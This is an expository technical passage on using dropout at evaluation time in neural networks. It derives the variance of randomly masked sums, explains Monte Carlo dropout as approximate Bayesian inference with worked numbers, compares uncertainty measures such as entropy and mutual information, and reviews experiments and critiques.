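# Dropout at evaluation time: estimating uncertainty and testing robustness to removed neurons

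## What is dropout, and what does it do to a network's output?

Dropout is a technique for training neural networks. At every training step, it switches off a new random selection of the network's neurons. The finished network normally runs with all of its neurons on. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to do well on its training examples and much worse on new ones.

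Dropout can also stay on after training. Monte Carlo dropout runs one input through the network many times with different neurons missing, then uses the average output as the prediction and the spread to estimate uncertainty. A robustness test gradually increases the share of missing neurons to find where the trained network fails. Both methods depend on how randomly removing terms changes a sum, and most of that can be worked out by hand.

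### Layers, units and two ways of keeping score

*Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley, 2026) uses a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers. These numbers pass through two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units each, and then to ten outputs, one per digit.

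A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. In this network the function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. The ten output units skip this function, and their totals are called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the ten exponentials. Training adjusts the weights and biases so that the network gives the correct class a high probability on the training images.

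A convolutional network, the kind common in image recognition, slides a small filter over the image to produce a grid of activations called a feature map. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) explains that neighbouring points on the map are so strongly correlated that removing single points has little effect. One remedy is to drop entire maps. "Unit" therefore means one neuron in an ordinary layer and one feature map in a convolutional layer.

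Two scores measure how well the network does on test images. Accuracy is the share of images for which the largest logit belongs to the correct digit. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit, averaged over the images, so lower is better. Loss is the finer measure because it also depends on the network's confidence. Pan and colleagues compare a correct answer given with 99 percent confidence and one given with 51 percent. Both count equally toward accuracy, but the first has a loss of 0.01 and the second 0.67. Loss also has no upper limit. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.30, while one that gives the correct digit a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9, so a confidently wrong network can do much worse than one that guesses at random.

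### Why dropout exists, and why it usually goes off

Dropout was originally meant to reduce co-adaptation, in which a feature detector helps only in the context of several other specific detectors, as Hinton and colleagues describe it. Training adjusts each weight given what all the other units are currently doing, so one unit can end up compensating for another's errors. A network with co-adapted units can fit the training set very well and then fail on new data. Pan and colleagues give a toy example in which one unit detects vertical strokes and a neighbouring unit depends on it to recognise the digit 1. If the first unit errs, the whole prediction may be wrong.

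Dropout makes such arrangements unreliable on purpose. For each training example the program draws a mask, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per unit. An entry is zero with probability p, the dropout rate, independently of the other entries. The program multiplies the activations by the mask, computes the loss, and adjusts the weights as though the masked units did not exist. Then it draws a new mask. (Some of the literature writes p for the probability that a unit stays, including Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, the fullest early account; where they have 0.8 for input pixels, the dropout rate is 0.2.)

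A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, each producing a different "thinned" network from the same weights. Training samples only a tiny fraction of these networks, most only once. A unit that is useful only when five particular other units are present will often run without some of them. At a dropout rate of 0.5, all five are kept in one pass out of 32 on average.

Dropout reduced error on benchmarks of the time, though by varying amounts. On MNIST, Hinton and colleagues reported that the best earlier result for a plain feedforward network was 160 errors in 10,000 test images. They got about 130 by dropping half the hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights, and about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the input pixels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Srivastava and colleagues reported that error fell from 43.48 to 37.20 percent. On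 a set of Reuters newswire articles, it fell only from 31.05 to 29.62 percent.

The evidence that dropout works is stronger than the evidence that it works by breaking up co-adaptation. Srivastava and colleagues tested this explanation directly by training two networks with 256 hidden units to reproduce MNIST images, one with dropout and one without, and plotting what each unit responds to. The reconstruction errors were similar. With dropout, the units looked like detectors of edges, strokes and spots, whereas without it hardly any unit seemed to detect anything meaningful on its own. This suggests that dropout reduces co-adaptation, but the plots were judged by eye. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) analyses models with no hidden units, in which dropout acts approximately as a penalty on large weights. The penalty is smaller for weights on features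 that are rare but informative. Both accounts can be true, and the penalty account contains the formula that matters most for dropout at evaluation time.

Dropout is switched off after training mostly to save computation. If we view dropout as training many thinned networks, the ideal prediction would be an average over all 2ⁿ of them for a network with n units, which is infeasible for all but small networks. Hinton and colleagues instead proposed the "mean network", which keeps every unit and halves the outgoing weights because twice as many units are active as during training. For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, a single pass through the mean network gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of all the thinned networks' predictions. For deeper networks it is an approximation, which Srivastava and colleagues tested on MNIST by averaging the predictions of k randomly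 thinned networks. The average matched the single pass at about 50 networks and was slightly better with more, though the difference was well within one standard deviation.

Their comparison still has some noise from the random choice of masks. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) removes this noise by using ReLU networks small enough to list every thinned version. The experiment compared the exact geometric average with the single pass on seven tasks, with 50 trained networks for each. The plots show the relative difference in test error because the differences would otherwise not be visible.

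So switching dropout off loses almost no accuracy and saves dozens of passes. But the single pass returns one number instead of one from each thinned network, so it doesn't show how much those networks disagree.

### Two conventions for keeping the scale right

Halving the weights is one case of a general correction. With a share p of the units off, the next layer receives on average only 1 − p of its usual input, so a network trained this way gets too much input when all the units return. Weight scaling corrects this after training by multiplying the outgoing weights by 1 − p and leaving all the units on. Inverted rescaling corrects it during training by dividing every surviving activation by 1 − p, so the finished network needs no adjustment. With this method and a dropout rate of 0.5, an activation of 2 becomes 0 half the time and 4 half the time, which averages 2.

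Srivastava and colleagues call the two methods equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are suitably adjusted, and Labach and colleagues agree that they have the same effect. PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses the inverted form, according to *Beyond Folklore* (2019).

The equivalence holds when dropout is on during training and off afterwards. If dropout stays on after the weights have been halved, and new masks are applied at rate 0.5 without further correction, the next layer gets half the input it had on average in training. Part of any loss in performance then comes from this smaller input. Inverted rescaling avoids the problem because it corrects the scale each time a mask is applied. Pan and colleagues use it whenever dropout is active, with the rate that applies at that stage, so the expected activation stays the same even when the evaluation rate differs from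 the training rate.

### What removal does to a single sum

Take one output that is a plain weighted sum, such as a logit, and apply dropout only to the layer just below it. Write cᵢ for the contribution of unit i, its activation times the weight that connects it to the output. With everything on, and leaving aside the bias, which no mask touches, the output is

$$y = \sum_i c_i .$$

With dropout on and inverted rescaling, each contribution gets a random multiplier:

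$$\tilde y = \sum_i r_i c_i, \qquad r_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ \dfrac{1}{1-p} & \text{with probability } 1-p. \end{cases}$$

The average of the multiplier is (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 1, so the average output over all masks is y, the same as with dropout off. Its average square is (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p)² = 1/(1 − p), and subtracting the squared mean leaves a variance of 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p). A constant factor cᵢ multiplies a variance by cᵢ², and variances of independent terms add. Therefore

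$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y) = \frac{p}{1-p} \sum_i c_i^2 .$$

Srivastava and colleagues give the variance of the multiplier, in their notation with p and 1 − p exchanged, and Wager and colleagues give the result for the sum. (Readers who look up the latter will find an extra factor of one half in the displayed variance. It is a slip, as their next equation shows.)

Numbers make the formula easier to judge. Let the output be 1, and let it come either from 100 units that contribute 0.01 each or from one unit that contributes everything. The sum of squares is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is then:

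| Dropout rate p | Output of 1 spread over 100 equal units | Output of 1 carried by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |

In each row, the spread differs by a factor of ten across the columns, because it depends on the square root of the sum of squares, which differs by a factor of a hundred. Within each column, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the spread by nine. The bottom right entry is large relative to the output of 1 because the single unit is off in nine passes out of ten, giving an output of 0, and is on and rescaled in the tenth, giving an output of 10. The average output is still 1, although no single pass produces a value close to it.

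Dividing by the size of the output separates the two influences:

$$\frac{\operatorname{sd}(\tilde y)}{|y|} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}{|y|} .$$

The person running the test chooses the first factor. The second depends on the network and the input, and it is large when a few units contribute most of the output. The same procedure can therefore serve two purposes. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the first factor fixed and compares the spread of predictions across inputs, while the robustness test keeps the network and test set fixed and increases the first factor until the predictions fail.

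Dropout can also produce a large standard deviation when many units contribute to the output, because their contributions can have opposite signs. Suppose 50 units contribute 0.11 each and another 50 contribute −0.09 each. The total is 5.5 − 4.5 = 1, as before, but the sum of squares is 1.01, so at a dropout rate of 0.5 the standard deviation is 1.005, about the same as for the single unit. An output that is a small difference between two large opposing totals is therefore as exposed to random removal as one that depends on a single neuron. This arrangement is close to co-adaptation, in which some units correct what others do, and a training procedure that penalizes this variance will tend to discourage it.

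Replacing one unit with k copies, each making 1/k of the original contribution, divides the variance by k. Srivastava and colleagues considered whether networks might learn to make many copies, but thought this a poor solution for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor code for a noisy channel. The copies protect the output but use up units that could have detected something else.

Under the unscaled convention, which doesn't divide by 1 − p, the variance is p(1 − p) times the sum of squares, as in *Understanding Dropout* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2013). This variance peaks at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 1. Extreme dropout still isn't harmless, because the mean, (1 − p)y, shrinks faster than the standard deviation. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is the same under both conventions and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

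### Bends in the function

Everything so far holds for a sum. Baldi and Sadowski show that in a purely linear network, whose units only add and multiply by weights, one pass with suitably scaled weights computes the mean output under dropout exactly, regardless of the number of layers. Real networks also contain nonlinear functions such as ReLUs and softmaxes, so their average output under dropout generally differs from their output with dropout off.

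Dropout can change a ReLU's average output even when it leaves the average input unchanged. For example, if a ReLU receives contributions of +1 and −1, they sum to 0 without dropout, and the activation is 0. With a dropout rate of 0.5 and rescaling, each contribution is either doubled or set to 0. The sum is then +2 in a quarter of the passes, −2 in another quarter, and 0 in the rest, so its average is still 0. But the ReLU turns −2 into 0 and leaves +2 unchanged, so the average activation is 0.5.

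If a total z has noise of mean zero added to it and then passes through a smooth function f, the average result differs from f(z) by about half the second derivative of f at z times the variance of the noise. Wager and colleagues use this approximation to derive their penalty. The direction of the shift depends on which way f bends. In a two-class problem, for example, a logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, and noise of variance 1 on that logit lowers the average probability to about 0.84. Averaging over masks therefore tends to make a confident prediction less confident, even when the average logit has not changed.

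Baldi and Sadowski analysed logistic units, whose output lies between 0 and 1. For one such unit, the scaled single pass returns a normalised geometric mean of the outputs under all masks, rather than the desired ordinary mean. The two agree exactly only if the unit gives the same output under every mask, and the approximation should get worse as the variance across masks grows. They estimate the gap using a series cut off after the second-order term and conclude that it is always small. That seems right for modest noise but too optimistic for strong noise. For example, a logistic unit that outputs 0.99 under 60 percent of the masks and 0.01 under the others has a mean of 0.60, while the single pass returns 0.71.

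### Depth

When several layers use dropout, noise from the early layers passes through the later ones, which add their own. *Beyond Folklore* calculates the effect of one layer on the average squared activation. Dropout at rate p multiplies this average by 1 − p, and rescaling the activations by 1/(1 − p) multiplies it by 1/(1 − p)², for a net increase by a factor of 1/(1 − p). At a rate of 0.5, each layer doubles the average. In the worst case, a chain with a single unit in each layer, the doublings compound, so an output that would be 1 without dropout has variance 1 after one layer, 3 after two and 15 after four.

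Wide layers average much of this away, and training seems to reduce it further. Baldi and Sadowski trained an MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 units, dropping half the hidden units at each step. They then fixed the weights and an input and ran 10,000 random masks. The gap between a unit's true average activation and its activation in the single pass grew very slowly from layer to layer, and only for active units. The spread across masks did not noticeably increase in the upper layers. They attribute this partly to dropout training leaving most units near zero on any given input, so that dropping those units has little effect.

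That result is reassuring for the tested network, which was trained with the same kind of noise throughout. It may not hold for a network trained without dropout, or for one evaluated at a much higher dropout rate than it was trained with.

### When the noise reaches the margin

A classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit, so its accuracy depends on the margin, which is the correct logit minus the largest incorrect logit. The margin is also a weighted sum over the units of the last hidden layer, so the variance formula applies to it, with cᵢ now standing for what unit i adds to the correct logit minus what it adds to the incorrect one. Almost no mask changes the answer when the standard deviation is small compared with the margin, but some do when the two are similar in size.

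Treating the noisy margin as normally distributed gives an estimate of how often this happens. Wager and colleagues consider this reasonable for dropout because of the central limit theorem, under which sums of many small independent terms approach a normal distribution. The earlier example, with 50 units at 0.11 and 50 at −0.09, can represent a margin of 1. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.34, and well under 1 percent of passes give the wrong answer. At 0.5, the standard deviation is about 1, and 16 percent of passes are wrong. At 0.9, it is about 3, and 37 percent are wrong.

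The hundred equal units in the table, by contrast, all push the margin in the same direction, so no mask can make it negative, whatever the standard deviation. If all hundred are dropped at once, the result is a tie, which happens about three times in 100,000 passes at a dropout rate of 0.9. The number of answers that flip therefore depends on whether the remaining units can reverse the answer, as well as on the spread. A bell curve approximates the margin poorly when a few units dominate or only a few survive.

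Test images have a range of margins, and the network's answers change first on those with the smallest. Accuracy can therefore stay almost level as the noise grows, then fall quickly once the noise is as large as most images' margins. In the digit networks of Pan and colleagues, accuracy falls to 0.1 at high evaluation dropout rates, the same as blind guessing among ten digits. Cross-entropy can start to rise before any answer changes, because it increases as the network loses confidence in the correct answers. It can also exceed 2.30, the value for blind guessing, because at a dropout rate of 0.9 the rescaling multiplies each surviving activation by ten, and the few remaining units can then produce a very confident wrong answer.

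## How does Monte Carlo dropout turn repeated predictions into an uncertainty estimate?

In a single pass, a classifier can assign a probability close to 1 to an input that resembles nothing in its training data. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) illustrates this with a two-class problem whose training points all lie in one interval. Outside the interval, no data constrain the fitted function, so it can take a large value, which the softmax turns into near certainty. A single pass evaluates only this function, although others would fit the training points about as well and behave quite differently outside the interval.

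Monte Carlo dropout samples several alternative versions of the network, one for each dropout mask, and runs the same input through each. Srivastava and colleagues had already averaged predictions made this way. Gal and Ghahramani also measured how much the predictions varied, and argued from Bayesian statistics that this variation estimates the model's uncertainty.

### The procedure

For a network that predicts a number, the steps are:

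1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay, which adds a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss.
2. Run the new input through the network T times with dropout on. Draw fresh masks for every pass, and keep the dropout rate and the scaling from training.
3. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
4. Compute the variance of the T outputs and add 1/τ. The precision τ is the inverse of the variance of the noise in the data.

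With ŷₜ for the output of pass t, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\bar y = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t^2 - \bar y^2 .$$

Suppose five passes return 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 1.9 and 2.3. Their average is 2.1 and their variance is 0.052. If the noise in the data has a variance of 0.05, the total variance is 0.102, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.32.

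The formula adds two kinds of uncertainty. The variance across passes represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, so more training data can reduce it. The 1/τ term represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, such as an imprecise sensor. Collecting more data does not remove aleatoric uncertainty, as *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* (2019) points out. Since 1/τ is the same for every input, only the variance across passes can show that one input is harder than another. For a single weighted sum, the formula in the previous section gives this variance, but in a deep network we have to estimate it by running the passes.

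A standard deviation is hard to interpret on its own. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn that the estimates are not calibrated and can differ in scale from one dataset to another. A standard deviation of 5 is high if nearly all other inputs get between 0.2 and 2, but low if most get between 10 and 15. Gal and Ghahramani suggest ranking each new input's uncertainty against the values for existing data.

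### From random masks to a distribution over weights

Ordinary training returns one value for each weight. Bayesian statistics instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It starts with a prior, which describes plausible weights before anyone has seen the data, and uses the training data to update it to a posterior. A prediction then averages over all possible weights, each counted according to its posterior probability:

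$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega .$$

Here ω stands for all the weights and D for the training data. In a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 50 units in the first hidden layer, that layer alone has 39,200 weights, and nobody can compute the integral exactly. Variational inference, a standard workaround, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as its form permits.

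Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that imitates dropout. For each layer, take a fixed matrix M of weights and set a random selection of its columns to zero:

$$W = M \cdot \operatorname{diag}(z_1, \ldots, z_K), \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p. \end{cases}$$

Column j holds the weights that lead out of unit j in the layer below, so setting the column to zero has the same effect as switching that unit off. Drawing a mask therefore amounts to drawing a set of weights from q. Training adjusts the entries of M but leaves the dropout rate p at the value the user set.

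The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under q of the logarithm of the ratio between q and the posterior. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Bayes' rule lets us rewrite it without the posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega \mid D)\big) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \int q(\omega) \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega)\, d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big) \;+\; \log p(D) .$$

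The last term does not depend on q, so we can ignore it when choosing q. The sum over the N training examples is small when weights drawn from q fit the data well. The divergence term grows as q moves away from the prior p(ω), which discourages large weights.

Gal and Ghahramani estimate the remaining integral for each training example with a single draw from q, which means using one fresh mask per example, as ordinary dropout training already does. Each estimate is noisy but right on average, and training takes so many small steps that the noise largely cancels.

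What remains is to show that the terms match the usual loss. If the data have normally distributed noise with precision τ, then −log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω) is τ/2 times the squared error, plus a constant. If the prior gives every weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/l, the divergence from the prior is approximately (1 − p)l²/2 times ‖M‖², the sum of the squared entries of M, plus a constant. The factor 1 − p appears because each column is present in only that share of the draws. Dividing everything by τN leaves

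$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{2}(y_n - \hat y_n)^2 \;+\; \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2\tau N}\,\|M\|^2 ,$$

with a similar penalty on the biases. This is the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay. For classification, cross-entropy takes the place of the squared error and τ equals 1.

On this argument, training a network with dropout and weight decay already fits q, the approximate posterior over the network's weights. Each evaluation pass with a fresh dropout mask samples weights from q, and averaging the predictions gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the Bayesian integral, hence the method's name. The method therefore works without retraining on existing networks that were trained with dropout.

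The main result in the 2016 paper is about a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next. The user must specify how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated, and in the network the choice of nonlinearity and prior determines this correlation. Gal and Ghahramani note in the appendix that the argument also applies directly to a neural network with uncertain weights, which is the version described above.

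The match is less exact than Gal and Ghahramani's phrase "mathematically equivalent" suggests. The approximation of the divergence needs wide layers. Also, because q is concentrated on exact values, such as zero, its divergence from a smooth prior is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani therefore replace each exact value with a normal distribution so narrow that a computer would in effect round its draws to the centre (their example has a standard deviation of 10⁻³³). The narrow width adds a large amount to the divergence, but they keep the width fixed, so the added amount does not affect which weights training selects.

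The derivation also assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but convolutional networks often have it only near the output. According to the appendix, such a network combines a Bayesian treatment of some weights with single best estimates of the others, so the spread of its predictions cannot reflect uncertainty about the layers without dropout. Even with dropout everywhere, minimising the divergence finds the best q of this particular form, which may still be a poor match for the posterior.

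### The precision

The coefficient of ‖M‖² in the last formula must equal the weight decay λ. Solving for τ gives the precision identity:

$$\tau = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda} .$$

Gal and Ghahramani write p for the probability of keeping a unit, so their formula has p where this one has 1 − p. Putting a dropout rate of 0.1 straight into their version gives one-ninth of the correct precision. This mistake is easy to make because their descriptions of experiments use "dropout probability" for the share of units removed. The 2 in the denominator applies when the loss uses half the squared error, and disappears when it uses the full squared error.

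With 1,000 training examples, a dropout rate of 0.1, l = 1 and λ = 0.0000225, the precision is 20, which gives the noise variance of 0.05 in the earlier example. Doubling λ would double the noise variance to 0.1, although the data would be no noisier. The identity calculates the noise level from the user's regularisation choices, so its accuracy depends on those choices. For their regression benchmarks, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the τ that gave the best predictions on validation data and used the identity to set the weight decay. They chose l, the prior length-scale, based on the range of the data. A larger l expresses a belief that the function varies slowly, and it penalises large weights more heavily.

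### Two kinds of uncertainty in classification

A classifier returns a probability for each class. To get the prediction, average the softmax probabilities from the T passes, class by class. The predictive entropy is the entropy of this average:

$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c .$$

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. For two classes, the maximum is 1 bit with base-2 logarithms, or about 0.693 nats with natural logarithms, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) uses.

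Predictive entropy combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) therefore favours the mutual information between the label and the weights as a measure of the epistemic part. We can estimate it by subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes:

$$\mathrm{MI} = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t] .$$

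The subtracted term is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that a typical pass has on its own. What remains comes from disagreement between passes. Three sets of passes with the same average of 0.5 show the difference, in bits:

| Probability of class 1 in the passes | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of a pass | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 in half, 0.3 in half | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
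| 0.99 in half, 0.01 in half | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

If every pass gives 0.5, the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, because the thinned networks all agree and choosing between them would not reduce it. A digit so smudged that it could be a 1 or a 7 might produce this result. If half the passes give 0.99 and the other half 0.01, nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic, because each thinned network gives a clear answer but the training data do not determine which of them is right.

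*DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* explains mutual information as the amount we would learn about the weights from the true label. If half the passes predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01, the label would almost rule out half the thinned networks, so the mutual information is nearly one bit. If every pass predicts 0.5, the label would not favour any of the networks, so the mutual information is zero. A value of zero therefore shows only that the passes agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer.

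Recent papers still use this split. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes mutual information as the reducible part of a convolutional network's uncertainty. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) calculates mutual information for every pixel of an image, using 30 passes and a dropout rate of 0.3. It prefers this measure to variance, arguing that the variance of a binary prediction is highest near an average of 0.5, whether or not the passes agree. That is true of p̄(1 − p̄), the variance of a label drawn from the average prediction, but not of the variance across passes, which is zero when every pass gives 0.5.

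A better reason to prefer mutual information is that it can distinguish disagreements that have the same variance. Passes split evenly between probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 have the same variance as passes split evenly between 0 and 0.1, but the mutual information is 0.007 bits in the first case and 0.052 bits in the second. The second disagreement is more serious because half the thinned networks rule the class out while the rest give it a one-in-ten chance.

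### How many passes?

Monte Carlo dropout runs T forward passes for every input, which takes T times the computation of an ordinary prediction, but it adds no computation to training. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel, so the user need not wait longer, though the total computation stays the same. If only the last layers have dropout, the program can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the computation after the first dropout mask. The network in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* drops feature maps just before the part that makes the final prediction, so its 30 passes could share most of their computation.

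The estimate has some error because it uses a limited number of random masks. If s is the true standard deviation of the outputs across masks, the average of T passes has a standard error of s/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many passes. For outputs that are roughly normally distributed, the relative error in the estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(T − 1)):

| Passes T | Standard error of the average, as a share of s | Relative error of the estimated spread |
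|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 24% |
| 30 | 18% | 13% |
| 100 | 10% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 2% |

Ten passes are enough to separate inputs whose spreads differ by a factor of three, but too few for a difference of 20 percent. Estimates from few passes are also too low on average. At T = 10, the variance as defined above is on average 10 percent too small, which dividing by T − 1 instead of T would correct. The mutual information estimate is always zero with one pass, and with ten passes it averages about 0.07 bits below the true value of 0.92 in the 0.99 and 0.01 case. More passes make the estimate of the spread more accurate without reducing the spread itself.

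### The experiments of 2016

Gal and Ghahramani first tested whether uncertainty grows away from the training data. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units, at dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2, on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. None of the networks reproduced the curve's regular rise and fall beyond the training period. At a point far from the data, the five-layer ReLU network with dropout off predicted an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still poor, but the standard deviation was larger. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for the plots but found that far fewer, such as ten, gave a reasonable estimate.

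With ReLU units, the uncertainty kept growing with distance from the data, but with hyperbolic tangent units, whose activations stay between −1 and 1, it levelled off. The plot for the hyperbolic tangent network shows eight standard deviations instead of two so that the band is visible. Gal and Ghahramani attribute the difference to the two networks approximating different Gaussian processes. An input can therefore lie far outside the training data and still produce only a modest spread of predictions.

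Hyperbolic tangent networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different amounts of uncertainty but ended training with almost the same amount. In a single sum with fixed weights, the higher rate would make the spread 1.5 times as large, so training probably changed the weights enough to compensate. This comparison covers only two rates on one small dataset, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

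In a second regression test, Gal and Ghahramani removed segments from the middle of a dataset of reconstructed solar irradiance measurements. The spread increased over the gaps, as it should, but they found the predictions overconfident. They attribute this to variational inference, which underestimates uncertainty unless the true posterior has the same form as q.

For classification, they trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer. They then rotated one image of the digit 1 in steps to make 12 images, and ran each through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images classified as 5, the logits of the leading classes overlapped across passes, and the softmax probabilities ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A system could pass such images to a person.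 The example shows what useful uncertainty would look like, but one rotated digit is not enough to measure how often a large spread accompanies a wrong answer.

The regression benchmarks were a more systematic test. They covered ten datasets with between 308 and 515,345 examples, and mostly averaged the results over 20 random splits into training and test data. The networks were small, with 50 hidden units, and the dropout rates were only 0.05 or 0.005. The strongest competitor was probabilistic backpropagation, a method that Hernández-Lobato and Adams had designed specifically to estimate uncertainty in neural networks. One score was the root-mean-square error of the predictions. The other was the test log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the true value, which penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution. Five of the ten datasets show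 the range of results:

| Dataset | Error, probabilistic backpropagation | Error, dropout | Log-likelihood, probabilistic backpropagation | Log-likelihood, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.01 ± 0.18 | 2.97 ± 0.19 | −2.57 ± 0.09 | −2.46 ± 0.06 |
| Concrete strength | 5.67 ± 0.09 | 5.23 ± 0.12 | −3.16 ± 0.02 | −3.04 ± 0.02 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.10 ± 0.00 | 0.10 ± 0.00 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |
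| Protein structure | 4.73 ± 0.01 | 4.36 ± 0.01 | −2.97 ± 0.00 | −2.89 ± 0.00 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.11 ± 0.09 | −1.63 ± 0.02 | −1.55 ± 0.03 |

Gal and Ghahramani claim that dropout significantly improved both error and log-likelihood on every dataset, except for the error on the yacht data. The log-likelihoods support this better than the errors do. Dropout had a higher log-likelihood on all ten datasets, but the errors were equal to two decimal places on two of them, and the difference in error on the Boston data is much smaller than the standard errors. Repeating the Boston experiment without dropout gave a log-likelihood of −2.59, slightly worse than probabilistic backpropagation, so dropout does seem responsible for the higher log-likelihood there.

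The comparison matched running time only roughly, and dropout used ten times as many passes through the training data. Some examples used to choose the settings were also later used for testing. A 2018 rerun of the published code with separate tuning for each split gave similar or better scores, so this overlap doesn't seem to explain the results.

The last experiment used dropout to help an agent explore a simulated two-dimensional world. The agent had nine "eyes" and five possible actions, and it gained reward for reaching red circles and lost it for reaching green ones. A network with two hidden layers of 50 units estimated the value of each action. The standard agent used the epsilon-greedy rule, mostly choosing the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. The dropout agent ran a single pass with a fresh mask, at a dropout rate of 0.1, and took the action with the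 highest estimate. This is a form of Thompson sampling, which chooses the best action according to one random draw from the model's current distribution over value estimates. The dropout agent therefore varies its choice mostly when different masks give different actions the highest estimate.

After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent's average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, while the standard agent needed 175. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani attribute this to the agent still making random moves when the standard agent only exploited what it had learned. The agents differed both in their exploration rule and in whether their networks were trained with dropout, so the experiment can't show how much of the faster start came from better uncertainty estimates.

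## Does the spread of predictions measure what the model does not know?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as training data accumulate and rise for inputs unlike the training data. Critics of Monte Carlo dropout have found cases where the spread of its predictions does neither. They have also questioned the argument that dropout approximates Bayesian inference. Even if the approximation is poor, the spread can still be larger for inputs that the network gets wrong, which may be all a user needs.

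### A spread that ignores the amount of data

Osband (2016) made his objection in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* using a linear model simple enough to solve by hand. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021) corrected his calculation of the best weights and extended the analysis in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*. Osband's model has K weights, no inputs and no bias. Its output is the sum of the weights left after random masking, and training pushes this sum toward the average ȳ of n observed values.

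Suppose, as Verdoja and Kyrki do, that all the weights converge to the same value w. Without rescaling, the output has mean K(1 − p)w and variance Kp(1 − p)w². Its expected squared distance from ȳ is the variance plus the squared gap between the mean and ȳ:

$$K p(1-p)\,w^2 + \big(K(1-p)\,w - \bar y\big)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight, and putting that weight into the variance gives the spread after training:

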